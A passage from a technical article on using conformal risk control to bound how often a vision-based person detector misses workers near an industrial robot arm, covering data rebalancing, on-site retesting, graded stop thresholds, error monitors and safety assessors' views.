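TR 5469 also suggests giving rare but dangerous events a larger share of the data, in proportion to their risk. In the earlier example, the 50 crouching people among 999 had the lowest scores, and the detector missed 49 of them. Suppose the engineer instead records 500 crouching people and 499 upright ones. A 5% budget still allows 49 misses, but now out of 500 crouching people. In service, the detector would miss about 10% of crouching people and, if they make up 5% of visitors, about 0.5% of everyone.

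The 5% bound then applies to the artificial mix of groups. It remains conservative for the real mix only if the engineer has increased the share of the groups that are hardest to detect. Doing so lowers the detection threshold and causes more false alarms.

This use depends less on exchangeability than the other three. If conditions in the hall change, the threshold may no longer be a good choice, but the safety case does not use it as evidence of the miss rate in service.

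### Testing each site and each change

A guarantee from one hall may not hold in another, and Braband and Schäbe accept copies of a learned system only if all the copies operate in similar environments. Testing in the cell itself addresses this problem, and TR 5469 recommends repeating the final on-site test of a stopping function several times. It also advises developers to plan which events will lead to a change and what they will do then. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, nobody can trace the effects of retraining to particular parts of a network, so every retraining requires validating the whole system again.

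The engineer can recalibrate with the conformal rule and then test the resulting threshold on new encounters. Suppose the requirement is 95% confidence that at most 5% of encounters are dangerous. Fifty-nine encounters with none dangerous would meet it, but a cell with a true rate of 1% would pass that test only 55% of the time. A test of 181 encounters that allows up to four dangerous ones gives the same confidence, and the same cell would pass it 96% of the time.

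At five visitors an hour, the longer test takes 36 hours of operation, during which the old fence or a reduced speed has to protect the visitors. Volunteers could stage it in an afternoon, but repeated walks by the same few people are not independent, and people who know about the test may not crouch beside the arm as a mechanic would. The staged result also covers only that day's light, clothing and cartons.

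The required 5% is also 250,000 times the budget for PL d. A pass therefore can't show that the cell is safe enough, though it rules out a large loss of performance, such as one caused by a badly aimed camera. A failure is more informative, because a detector that misses one visitor in ten during an easy test should not control the arm.

### Slowing or stopping the robot at run time

The uses so far apply before the cell goes into service or after a change. Conformal methods can also produce a signal while the arm is running, because many of them return a set of possible answers instead of one. SeqCRC, for example, attaches a set of classes to every box. The controller can stop the arm if the set for a moving shape contains both "cart" and "person", and let it continue if the set contains only "cart".

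The controller could use two thresholds to grade its response. With 999 calibration images, a 5% budget sets the threshold at the 50th-lowest score, and a 1% budget sets it at the 10th-lowest. The controller could stop the arm for any box at or above the higher threshold and slow it for a box between the two. On average, at most 5% of people would then fail to stop the arm, and at most 1% would get no reaction at all. A jacket that scores between the thresholds would slow the arm but not halt production. The slower speed would have to be safe for a person that close to the arm.

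Neither arrangement gives a warning on the frame in which the detector fails. The threshold is the same for every frame, so it contains no information about the current one, and a miss gives the controller the same output as an empty floor. The worker behind the carton had a box with a score of 0.12, and the controller could treat such a score as a sign of doubt. That amounts to adding a lower threshold with a milder response, and a person whose box scores below 0.12 would still be missed. If the network returns no box for a person, there is no score to compare, set of classes to inspect or margin to enlarge.

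A classifier that judges the whole image would not need a box. It could return "occupied", "empty" or both, and the arm could slow down whenever it returned both. Suppose the engineer calibrates it so that the set includes "occupied" for at least 95% of images with a person. In the remaining images with a person, the set will usually contain only "empty", just as it does when nobody is there, so a set with a single label is not evidence that the label is right.

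A separate monitor might catch the detector's errors. TR 5469 describes monitors that check a network's input, output or internal activity and switch to a simple back-up, such as cutting the power. It also warns that classifiers often fail silently, with a wrong but confident output. Many monitors look for images unlike the training data, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that unusual images can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. New overalls might trigger such a monitor even though the detector finds the wearer, while a crouching worker whom the detector misses might not if the image is otherwise ordinary. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches.

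A conformal method can bound how often the monitor stays silent when the detector misses a person. The engineer would fix the detector's threshold, collect a second set of encounters and calibrate the monitor only on the people the detector missed. If the detector misses at most 5% of people and the monitor stays silent for at most 20% of those, at most 1% get no reaction from either. Multiplying the two rates doesn't require independence, because the 20% applies only to people the detector missed. However, 1,000 new encounters would contain only about 50 such people, so the bound on the monitor's silence could not go below 1/51, or about 2%. The combined bound could reach 0.1% at best, which is still 5,000 times the budget for PL d.

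### Views from industry and from assessors

A group around the French railway company SNCF and the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry has done the most to apply these methods to object detectors. In *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection*, Andéol and Masséna (2025) call conformal prediction "an ideal tool" for meeting the growing need to certify machine learning, because it gives tight guarantees at any desired error rate. They add that complex vision systems are still hard to cover, since most methods deal only with the position or the class of an object.

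A conformal bound cannot guarantee "any desired error rate" when data are scarce. If each of the 41 journeys in the group's earlier recordings counts as one example, the guaranteed error rate for a signal on a new journey could not be lower than 1/42, or 2.4%.

Kurzidem and colleagues expect less from measured rates, arguing that tests of a network yield limited data that is open to interpretation. They conclude that a safety argument also needs qualitative reasons. In the robot cell, one such reason, which a miss rate cannot show, would be that the motion detection does not depend on a person's appearance, so a fire protection suit should not defeat it. But qualitative properties often have to be shown with numbers too. In one of their examples, slight noise must not cause more than 0.01% new errors, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent images without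 a new error.

Braband and Schäbe differ more sharply from the conformal approach. They want the developer to disclose the model to the assessor, and they consider analysing it the main part of the assessment, whereas a conformal guarantee doesn't depend on the model's inner workings. An assessor who agrees with them could accept the bound as a measurement and still refuse approval, because the bound doesn't explain why the detector misses certain people.

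To avoid such an analysis, Braband and Schäbe suggest adding a simple conventional system that has the required SIL and blocks every dangerous decision. Morikawa and Matsubara propose a similar design, in which a monitor takes over the safety requirement so that the network no longer counts as safety-related. This would be the most conventional solution for the cell, but a light barrier that can override the network would also stop the arm for every cart. The network would then add little, unless the conventional system guards only a small area close to the arm.

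None of these authors describes a certified product or an assessor's approval that relies on a conformal bound. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application. They set researchers a much simpler problem. Given points on a plane that belong to two classes, and no knowledge of the process that generated them, under what assumptions can anyone justify a classifier for a given SIL, and how could an engineer check those assumptions in practice?

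Conformal risk control can bound a person detector's miss rate if the calibration data and the data encountered in use are exchangeable. For a function with rare demands, even the SIL 4 limit of one failure in 10,000 requires only 9,999 labelled points from the dangerous class. However, the method offers no general way to show that the exchangeability assumption holds, because a factory cannot draw a random sample of next year's visitors.
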